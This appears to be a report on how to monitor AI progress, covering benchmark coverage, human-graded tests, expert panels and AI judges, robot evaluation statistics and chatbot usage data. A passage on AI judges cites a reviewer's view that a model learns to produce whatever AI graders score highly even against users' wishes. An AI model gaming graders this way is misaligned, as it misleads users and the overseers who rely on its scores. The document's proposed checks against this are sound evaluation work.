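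The benchmarks' subjects were more evenly distributed than their scoring methods. Code generation accounted for 5.7% of the benchmarks and alignment (making AI behave as intended) for 8.1%, so researchers do build benchmarks for subjects that are hard to define. They often do this by testing a part of the subject where questions have short answers. For example, a test of social understanding may ask what the characters in an invented conversation believe, which can't show whether AI can calm an angry customer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

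The review stops in 2024 and counts every benchmark equally, regardless of how many people use it. It also leaves out benchmarks that need audio or video.

Rules for combining benchmarks can narrow coverage further. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index leaves out WebDev Arena and similar benchmarks because they produce Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses against other competitors and have no maximum, instead of scores between 0 and 1. Head-to-head comparison suits work such as web design, where there is no correct answer but people can say which of two versions they prefer. Epoch AI also looks for widely used benchmarks, which favours those that are cheap to run.

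The exclusion of Elo ratings isn't inevitable. On the usual scale, a system that leads another by R points should win this share of their comparisons:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

A rating lead of 116 points, for example, corresponds to winning about 66% of the time. A monitor could therefore convert every rating into a win rate between 0 and 1 against one fixed opponent.

### What a single selection rule leaves out

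Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks also affect which ideas survive. When a field judges progress by a single rule, work that scores badly loses funding and attention, even if it would have become valuable later. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks, and most researchers switched to them. Neural networks became the basis of modern AI after computing power, data and training methods improved. Anyone who had followed only the leading scores would have had little reason to watch neural networks.

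An obvious objection is that benchmark-driven research has been very successful. Lotfi and colleagues agree, but reply that benchmarks could select neural networks only because a few researchers had kept working on them while they were unfashionable. A harder objection to answer is that nobody can observe the innovations that benchmarks prevented. Lotfi and colleagues admit this and compare their position to protecting biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but don't claim that benchmarks are the only cause.

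Their paper is about how to organise research, and its historical examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded, so it can't show how much benchmarks have held back the field. But it makes a distinction that is useful for choosing domains. The rules of Go determine who won a game, while people have to work out through discussion what would count as an AI system being safe or understandable. If monitoring requires a known answer, it will exclude every domain of the second kind, however fast AI is changing there.

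### The case for watching scorable domains anyway

If automatic rewards speed up training, AI should advance fastest in the domains where developers can use them, and those are largely the domains that are cheap to benchmark. A monitor that tracked coding and mathematics to save money would then also be tracking the domains where rapid progress is most likely.

Automatic rewards almost certainly help, given how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. The same domains are plausibly easy to benchmark, because a program that checks answers for training can also check them for a test. But the argument also depends on nothing else producing equally fast progress in the remaining domains, and there is much less evidence for that. AISI's finding that AI lags on hard-to-verify tasks concerns its level of performance, and only repeated measurement can show how quickly it is improving at them.

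Persuasion is a reason to doubt that progress depends on automatic scoring. Researchers had to pay for a very large experiment to measure how quickly GPT-4o became more persuasive. AI may have improved faster at coding over the same period, but it clearly improved at persuasion too. Developers can also train models without an automatic check by using people's preferences or another model's judgments as the reward.

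Automatic scores can also exaggerate how fast a domain is moving. According to *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a benchmark in practice measures the simplest way to raise its scores. At least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of image understanding, can be answered correctly without the image. In PostTrainBench, AI agents get ten hours on one chip to improve small models, and many people read the results as a sign of progress towards AI that improves itself. But in most runs, the two best agents trained the small models on reasoning written out by stronger models, which a company can't do to improve a model that is already the strongest.

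Research taste, meaning good judgement about which research is worth doing, shows what can happen when only part of a domain is easy to score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and is now above an expert baseline. In the paper's own test in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

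*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a wider gap when it compared AI-written research proposals with the papers that a research community later produced. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, AI agents fell well short of human researchers, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. This method could penalise an AI for having better ideas than people, but expert reviewers who didn't know who wrote each proposal gave the worst assessments to those whose ideas no human paper shared.

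These results partly support the defence, since taste in experiments has shown the fastest reported growth. But anyone who tracked only that part of research taste would have concluded that AI's judgement had passed the experts', when AI was still weak at choosing questions.

### Two tests that people grade

The defence is easier to check where people have graded AI's work repeatedly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) both compare AI with professionals on work that mostly has no single correct answer. *GDPval* covers occupations chosen by their total wages within the largest sectors of the US economy. *Remote Labor Index* consists mostly of finished projects bought from freelancers.

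| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 mainly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Average human working time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What graders decide | Which of two or more unlabelled pieces of work is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work |
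| Average time per grading | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Best AI score in 2025 | 47.6% at least as good as the human's | 2.5% at least as good as the human's |

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with precise instructions, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve video, architecture or game design. Two tests of "knowledge work" can therefore give very different impressions of AI progress.

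GDPval's grading is expensive. For its main results, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt the 220 public tasks three times and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. They put the cost of each grading at $86, so grading one model could cost about $170,000. The true figure is probably lower, because $86 is for an expert's first look at a task. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running the broad, automated HELM benchmark on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips for the open ones.

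The Remote Labor Index takes much less time to grade. Three people assess each of the 230 private projects, which takes about 131 hours per model, or a little over three weeks' work for one person. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work gets more complex.

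In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 230 projects, the typical sampling error in a score of 41.3% is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

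That jump is evidence that domains can move fast even when they can't be scored automatically. Between the same two models, scores rose by 23 points on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions with known answers, and 6 on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. Equal numbers of points aren't equal amounts of progress, and OSWorld had less than 17 points left to gain. But anyone monitoring AI progress who had skipped freelance work because it was expensive to grade would have missed one of the biggest changes of the year.

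The percentage of completed projects would have been a poor early warning, because every agent was close to zero in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare agents with one another and calculated Elo ratings, with the human standard set at 1,000. The ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, and newer models generally did better. These head-to-head ratings, which Epoch AI's index can't use, showed AI improving while the percentage of completed projects was still almost flat.

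Tests graded by people also favor work that is easy to grade. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform. They removed physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that graders couldn't easily assess in a web browser (such as back-end programming). This left 43 categories, of which 23 are in the final set. They also excluded tutoring and other projects that involve dealing with a client, and GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people. Neither test would show whether AI had suddenly become an excellent tutor or mediator.

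### Expert panels, rubrics and AI judges

Expert panels can cover domains without known answers, but experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between the pairs was 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% for judgements the researchers were strongly confident in.

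For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. Excluding pairs with closer scores makes the labels more reliable but the benchmark less able to detect small improvements. That may be acceptable if the main goal of monitoring is to catch large jumps.

A rubric, or list of specific requirements, makes grading quicker and more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics but dropped them because an AI's design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional. Models with similar rubric scores can also perform very differently in direct comparisons. In Anthropic's results for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same rubric scores, 61.2% and 61.8%, but their Elo ratings are 1800 and 1611. On the usual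 Elo scale, that gap means Opus's work should win about three out of four direct comparisons.

AI judges are far cheaper than experts, but their reliability varies a lot. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts. On TASTE, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, and small differences between models mean little.

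The comparison may also be unfair to the models, since the researchers could discuss their views before settling on them. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

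An unreliable judge makes real progress look smaller. Suppose AI's true win rate against professionals rises from 40% to 60%. If the judge is right 60% of the time and errs at random, the measured rate would rise only from 48% to 52%. If it is right 77% of the time, the measured rate would rise from about 45% to 55%. The weaker judge needs roughly seven times as many comparisons to detect the change equally well, though those comparisons could still be cheaper than paying experts.

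More comparisons don't correct a judge's systematic mistakes. In IdeaTaste's expert review, AI proposals came closest to human ones in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, so a judge that gives too much weight to presentation would consistently overrate them. Models may also learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at doing this for AI graders, even when the user wanted something else. This is one reviewer's impression, but a monitor that relied on AI judges could easily mistake the resulting higher scores for real improvement.

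A monitor can guard against this by having experts regrade a random sample of the AI judge's decisions in every round. If the judge's scores rise and the experts' don't, the models have probably become better at getting high scores from the judge without doing better work. When the monitor replaces the judge, it should have the new one grade some of last year's work, so that differences in grading aren't mistaken for changes in the models' ability.

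For some domains, a monitor may not need to hire graders. AISI suggests watching for officially judged wins in competitions that no program can grade, such as essay prizes. These competitions supply their own judges, and people already care about their standards. But a prize usually comes once a year and shows only whether AI won, so it would work better as a reason to test a domain properly than as an indicator on its own.

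## Robots and other physical capabilities

Physical abilities are expensive to measure because each attempt requires a robot, a workspace and usually a person to reset the scene. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that language benchmarks have no such resetting costs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that physical tasks are hard to score repeatably because surroundings are unpredictable, hardware differs and a task may have many valid solutions. A robot's score may rise because of a better gripper rather than better AI.

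Simulation removes most of the work of testing robots, since a program can reset a virtual kitchen at any time. But it simplifies the real world, and small differences can matter even between two simulations. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent practise chores with a simulated robot, but its practice with a lighter robot base and different cameras didn't transfer to the official version.

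Much of the public evidence consists of videos that companies chose to release. If a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works* that most robotics demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. One robot they saw watering plants didn't appear to be acting autonomously.

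### Why a few trials mislead

If a robot folds nine shirts out of ten, its true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is the 95% confidence interval. A robot with a true rate of 55.5% would fold nine or more only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.7% would fold nine or fewer about as rarely. Narrowing the range requires testing the robot on many more shirts.

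| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Changes from year to year are even harder to measure. If a robot's true success rate is 70% in both years and it is tested ten times each year, it has an 11% chance of appearing to improve by 30 percentage points or more.

Combining results from several tasks makes it easier to tell whether robots have improved. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares two robot policies, trained programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of 12 tabletop tasks on real robots. The new policy succeeded 57.9% of the time, while π0.5, a widely used older policy, succeeded 26.7% of the time. With 240 attempts, the margin of error on the new policy's average is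 about 6 percentage points, so the improvement is clear. With only 20 attempts on a single task, the margin can exceed 20 points, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about which tasks improved.

High reliability takes the most trials to confirm. To be 95% sure that a robot succeeds more than 99% of the time, a monitor would need about 300 attempts without a failure. Making pour-over coffee, another task in the same paper, takes about four minutes, so 300 attempts would take about 20 hours, not counting cleanup.

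One way to run more trials is to share the work. In RoboArena, volunteers run pairs of policies on real robots and pick the better one without knowing which is which. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours such tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials. The tournaments show which policy is better, but not whether either is reliable enough to use. They also depend on the volunteers, and some teams often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. For cable insertion and assembly, Rivière and Denain point to a challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency, and to a newer benchmark called Manipulation-Net.

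### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

For a report Epoch AI published in February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed existing evidence to avoid the cost of new trials. They defined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and looked for the best robot of any shape for each. Their criteria were reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer, which is the ability to cope with new objects and places. They rated each task on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment.

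| Task | Rating | Evidence or main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pick items of varying fragility | Production | Over 99% reliable in warehouses, according to roboticists |
| Inspect underwater sites | Production | Several years of commercial use |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Paying customers, but only in small areas |
| Transport a person through a building | Pilot | Airport wheelchairs work, but no robot does every step |
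| Sort packages | Validated in lab | 95% accuracy claimed in an uncut hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots have used only ports that are easy to reach |
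| Insert small objects | Significant limits | Can turn a key, but not shown with new locks |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have done parts of the job, never all of it |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills water and pours it on leaves |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |
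| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Handles one kind of plank while a person does the screwing |

Robots do best where mistakes are harmless or where people can design the surroundings for them. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. People can keep a warehouse the same for years, but at home they buy new pans and move the furniture. Rivière and Denain therefore consider transfer to new conditions the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume it unless a company has demonstrated it.

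Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot can work 20 hours a day, but that only partly makes up for its speed, because it would get through only as much work as a person does in 2 to 7 hours, which is less than one normal shift. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot folding laundry and go out.

Anyone could repeat this assessment every year without owning a robot, and it would be a good basis for light monitoring. But Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because enough demonstrations or deployments existed to judge them, so the list would omit a physical ability that no company had shown publicly. Many of the figures also come from the companies.

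Some of the gaps have started to close since February. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the robot walking, crouching and tying knots, but gives no success rates. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* collected some from other outlets: 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 44% for tying a trash bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. These rates are too low for home use on the two bag tasks, but closing a trash bag was one of the steps that Rivière and Denain had never seen a robot do.

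Transfer to new robots is improving too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for a smaller model on two kinds of robot introduced late in its training. With the most training data, the model succeeded 53.3% of the time on one and 75.6% on the other, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version. Google DeepMind still lists unfamiliar tasks as a weakness.

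Experts can also misjudge which physical tasks are hard. The creator of a set of robot challenges expected two of them, using a key and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. "I wildly underestimated what's possible," the creator told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). But Rivière and Denain put the company's average reliability on the challenges at about 52%, so its robots could do the tasks but not reliably.

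### RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K

The AI Index contrasts the best system's 89.4% success rate on RLBench with the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the winner fully completed 12.4% of the household tasks. The report's highlights describe the 12.4% figure as success on "real household tasks" and the contrast as between predictable labs and unpredictable homes. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, took the 12.4% figure to mean that humanoid robots fail at 88% of household tasks.

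Both benchmarks are simulations, as the same chapter later explains, so neither figure measures how well robots do in real homes. RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each to learn from. The BEHAVIOR Challenge uses full-length chores from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 activities based on surveys of what people want robots to do. In the 2025 challenge, a person controlling the simulated robot took an average of 6.6 minutes per chore, and the robot had to move between rooms, use both arms and do things in a workable order. The gap between 89.4% and 12.4% therefore mostly reflects how long and complicated the tasks are.

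Challenge entrants also get a Q-score, which gives partial credit for each part of the goal they achieve. The 2025 winner scored about 0.26, so it typically achieved about a quarter of the goal.

A year later, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, came second in the 2026 challenge with 41.2% full success and a Q-score of 0.615. The earlier 12% figure was therefore badly out of date by November. Their policy builds on Cosmos 3, a model that predicts video as well as actions.

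However, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) has 100 tasks instead of the previous edition's 50, in seven virtual homes instead of three, and allows less time. Judging by the average length of the demonstrations, the 50 new tasks take people about 5.1 minutes, so they may be easier. But easier tasks probably explain little of the rise in scores. On the old tasks alone, the Q-score of Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, rose from 0.260 to 0.371 even though the robot had 25% less time. Their new policy scored 0.392 on all 100 tasks, which implies about 0.41 on the new ones.

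A high score still wouldn't show that robots can handle unfamiliar chores. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's earlier paper, explains that the required actions are mostly the same as in the demonstrations, with no new tasks or kinds of object. Even a small change can make a robot fail. Larchenko and colleagues' score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to 0, probably in part because the tray was usually on a lower fridge shelf than in any demonstration.

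### General models in control of robots

Robotics benchmarks mostly test systems trained to control robots. A general language model that learned to use robots could apply its planning and reasoning to physical tasks, and its physical ability might then improve as quickly as its other abilities.

In tests at Anthropic in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave 12 models control of several robots, including a simulated humanoid, a robot arm and a four-legged robot (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026). The models could command the joints or the arm's movements directly, write a program to do so, train a new controller, or supervise an existing one. Most combinations of model and task had 35 trials, and the main arm tests had 200.

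With direct control of the arm, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model could get the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the simulation for legged robots paused while the models thought. Controlling the legs in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models issued less than one.

Small changes to the tools had a large effect on performance. When Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, could point a cursor at an object and get its distance, its success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Every model did better still when it supervised a trained policy. On familiar tasks, though, the policy did better without supervision, because the models overrode good actions. Berman and colleagues also tried three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone. The best models sometimes succeeded,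 but each model had only 36 trials.

Tests on a real four-legged robot were informal. Models could walk it to a marked table, but all failed to guide it around a loop of office corridors. One model detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November the evidence that general models can control robots was much stronger. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra practise on 27 of the challenge's tasks, where it could study demonstrations and save and restore the scene. Nobody changed the model's weights, so everything it learned was in its conversation and notes. In the evaluation, Astra wrote short programs that measured positions from depth images and sent the robot one goal at a time. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on 14 tasks, against 0.108 for the team's trained policy.

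The team had picked those 14 because the policy was weak at them and the agent had done better in trials, or because there was little to lose. This selection makes the gap look larger than it would on typical tasks. He and colleagues describe a fairer test, in which another team's system used Astra for all 100 tasks and completed 37%, close to the runner-up's 41.2%. The system made one attempt at each task, so the margin of error is nearly 10 points. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also cites an evaluation on another benchmark, RoboDojo, where Astra ranked above all 40 public robot policies in the comparison.

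These results don't show how much of the improvement since July came from the model, because the tasks were different and Astra had better tools. Larchenko and colleagues rebuilt those tools several times in the last ten days and think this mattered more than the wording of the prompts. Much smaller models may also benefit from tools. *RoboHarness* (2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with simple tools for selecting and tracking points, and averaged 0.445 on ten tasks from the 2025 challenge, but the prompt included a human-written procedure for each task.

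Astra was also slow and expensive. In Larchenko and colleagues' tests, a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was processing, whereas real objects would keep moving. Pouring and other fast movements remained difficult.

### Physical work guided by AI

AI can also affect physical work by talking people through it, as in the earlier example of machine repair. Counts of new robots don't measure this effect.

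To measure this, a monitor has to test people and AI together. The AI Index describes a growing case for such "centaur evaluations". For repairs, a monitor could plant the same fault in several pumps and ask beginners to fix it. Half the beginners, chosen at random, would get an AI guide, and the rest would get a manual and ordinary web search. The difference between the two groups in how many pumps work afterwards is the effect of the AI.

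Such a test needs a lot of people. If 30% succeed without AI and 60% with it, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 24 points with 30 beginners in each group, and about 13 points with 100. A simpler first step would be to give the model photographs and a beginner's description of the problem, then check its diagnosis. This would show whether the advice is right, but not whether a beginner could follow it. OpenAI's framework already allows for laboratory studies of this kind in biology, so a general monitor would learn more from a different field, such as machine repair or nursing.

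### How closely to monitor robots

There is a good case for monitoring robots only lightly. Robots need training data that someone has to collect with a machine or a detailed simulation, and the AI Index calls this the field's biggest constraint. METR found that self-driving was improving more slowly than any other domain it compared. Robots are also hard to hide. Free public figures show that Waymo's driverless taxis made around 450,000 trips a week by late 2025. California's regulator also publishes the number of paid trips in the state, which rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week.

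Deployment figures rise only after a capability exists, and better software can spread much faster than new hardware. The AI Index lists a humanoid on sale from $4,900 and a Chinese company that has made about 10,000 units. If a general model learned to control such machines well, their owners might need only a software update. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

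A monitor that waited for this to happen would also need time to build a test. The BEHAVIOR Challenge organisers collected 1,950 hours of demonstrations, and a physical test would also need robots, space and staff. Relying on other people's annual competitions is risky too. The 2026 challenge closed on 16 October, about a month after Astra's release, and Larchenko and colleagues got their agent working only a day or two before the deadline. If OpenAI had released Astra in November, the official results might not have included it until late 2027.

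Light monitoring is reasonable if it includes general models and a better test is ready. A monitor could run each leading model once on 50 simulated household tasks. At $30 an attempt, this would cost $1,500 per model, and with 50 tasks, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 50% would be unlikely to be due to chance. Because tools strongly affect results, the monitor should test the new model with both last year's tools and the best current ones. It could also arrange in advance for a robotics laboratory to repeat some of the tasks on real machines if the score jumped. The test of AI-guided repairs should have its own budget, because people could use AI this way for years without any robots.

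## What usage data show about advancing domains

AI companies usually have records of people's conversations with their chatbots, which they can sort and count to publish data on usage. These data cover far more kinds of task than any set of benchmarks. For example, they can include questions about pump repair even if no one has written a test of it. They may therefore reveal a domain that no one thought to monitor. But they record how people choose to use AI, which depends on much more than its capabilities.

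### From conversations to counts

To turn usage into an indicator, a company samples conversations or agent sessions and removes names and other identifying details. A language model then assigns each conversation or session to a category, such as a topic or a work task. The company counts how many fall into each category and repeats the process every few months to get a trend.

Anthropic's Economic Index began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025). The researchers used Clio, a tool in which Claude sorts conversations and people see only the totals. They matched conversations to O*NET tasks and counted a task as used only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Anthropic later added data from businesses that connect their software to Claude through its API (application programming interface). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of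 AI* (2026) describes an August 2025 sample of 1.9 million requests, about half of them from the API.

Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks in its November 2025 sample from Claude.ai, its consumer service, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Correcting software errors accounted for 6%. In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produces. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

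*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined use of OpenAI's consumer service, drawing on 1.5 million conversations according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. David Deming, a co-author, explains on the blog forklightning that GPT-5 sorted single messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The team checked the classifier against people's judgements of public conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3% and programming only 4.2%.

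OpenAI now updates these figures under the name Signals. Version 3.0 came out in October and covers 1 million messages a month. Rijo (2026) discusses it in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
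| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These shares are a poor measure of AI progress. They fell sharply for programming and mathematics, which were among the domains where AI advanced fastest.

### Why a share can fall while use grows

Suppose people send an AI 100 requests, 20 of them about legal problems. A year later they send 300, 40 of them about legal problems. Legal use has doubled, but its share has fallen from 20% to about 13% because other use has more than tripled.

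In the year from June 2024, ChatGPT messages grew nearly sixfold, with work messages growing 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold. Over roughly the same year, technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5%. Because the total grew so much, the number of technical help messages still rose to about 2.4 times what it had been.

Programmers also had other tools to move to. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and says that it probably underrepresents technical use. A monitor should therefore ask for total volumes as well as shares, covering all of a company's products.

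A domain's share of AI use also means little without knowing how much of people's work it makes up. In a study of Anthropic's research users, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so most of that share may reflect how much time they spend on it.

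### Four reasons for a rise

Use of AI for a task may rise because AI has become better at it, the price has fallen, a new product has made the task more convenient, or different people have started using the service.

Better capabilities and new products often arrive together, so their effects on usage are hard to separate. Images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). The rise alone can't show whether people came because the pictures were better or because the new feature was easier to find.

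A product can change how a company counts the same work. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, mainly through its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. One programming project can therefore add far more to the count than a single conversation would.

Price changes can coincide with product launches. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Their chart of user growth marks the launch of a Mac app and the opening of Codex to free and low-cost plans as one event, so the chart can't be used to separate the effect of price from that of convenience.

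Changes in who uses AI can look like changes in what it is good for. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. Deadlines can also change usage without any change in capability. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, tax questions were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May.

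A monitor can rule out some of these explanations by comparing the same weeks across years, keeping a list of launches and price cuts, and following groups of people who joined at the same time. Deming's post reports that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use of ChatGPT occurred within such groups, so new users can't explain most of it. If AI use for a task still rises after accounting for these factors, better capability becomes a more likely cause, although people may also have learned to use AI better.

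### Measures closer to capability

Success rates are more informative than usage counts. Anthropic has Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded, and its January report found that success rates are lower for tasks that would take a person longer. METR's time horizons show the same pattern.

But an overall success rate can fall while AI improves, because people give better AI harder work. In this hypothetical example, AI improves at both short and long tasks:

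| | Share of requests, year 1 | Success, year 1 | Share of requests, year 2 | Success, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 90% | 80% | 40% | 95% |
| Eight-hour tasks | 10% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| All tasks | 100% | 74% | 100% | 68% |

Success rates also vary with users' experience. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task. A company that attracts many beginners could therefore see its success rate fall even as its models improve. The most useful figure is the success rate for tasks of the same kind and length among users with similar experience.

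The length of the tasks people delegate is another promising measure. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of individual Codex users. The share of these users who made at least one request for a task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The rise is probably too large to be an accident of measurement, but some of it could come from people using Codex more. If 1% of all requests were for tasks that long, someone who sent 10 requests in a month would have about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who sent 40 would have a 33% chance. The share of requests that are this long would be a better measure than the share of users, though neither shows whether Codex finished the work.

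Usage data are more informative about AI's abilities when they show how often people correct its work. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions in which users made substantial corrections. Chatterji and colleagues used an automatic classifier to look for signs of satisfaction in users' follow-up messages to ChatGPT. By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), but the ratio was lowest for multimedia and technical help. Since coding was one of AI's best domains on benchmarks, the low ratio for technical help may mean that programmers asked for harder things or noticed mistakes more easily.

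People may make fewer corrections because they have stopped checking, even if the work hasn't improved. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A monitor could have experts check a small sample of uncorrected work to see how much of it is right.

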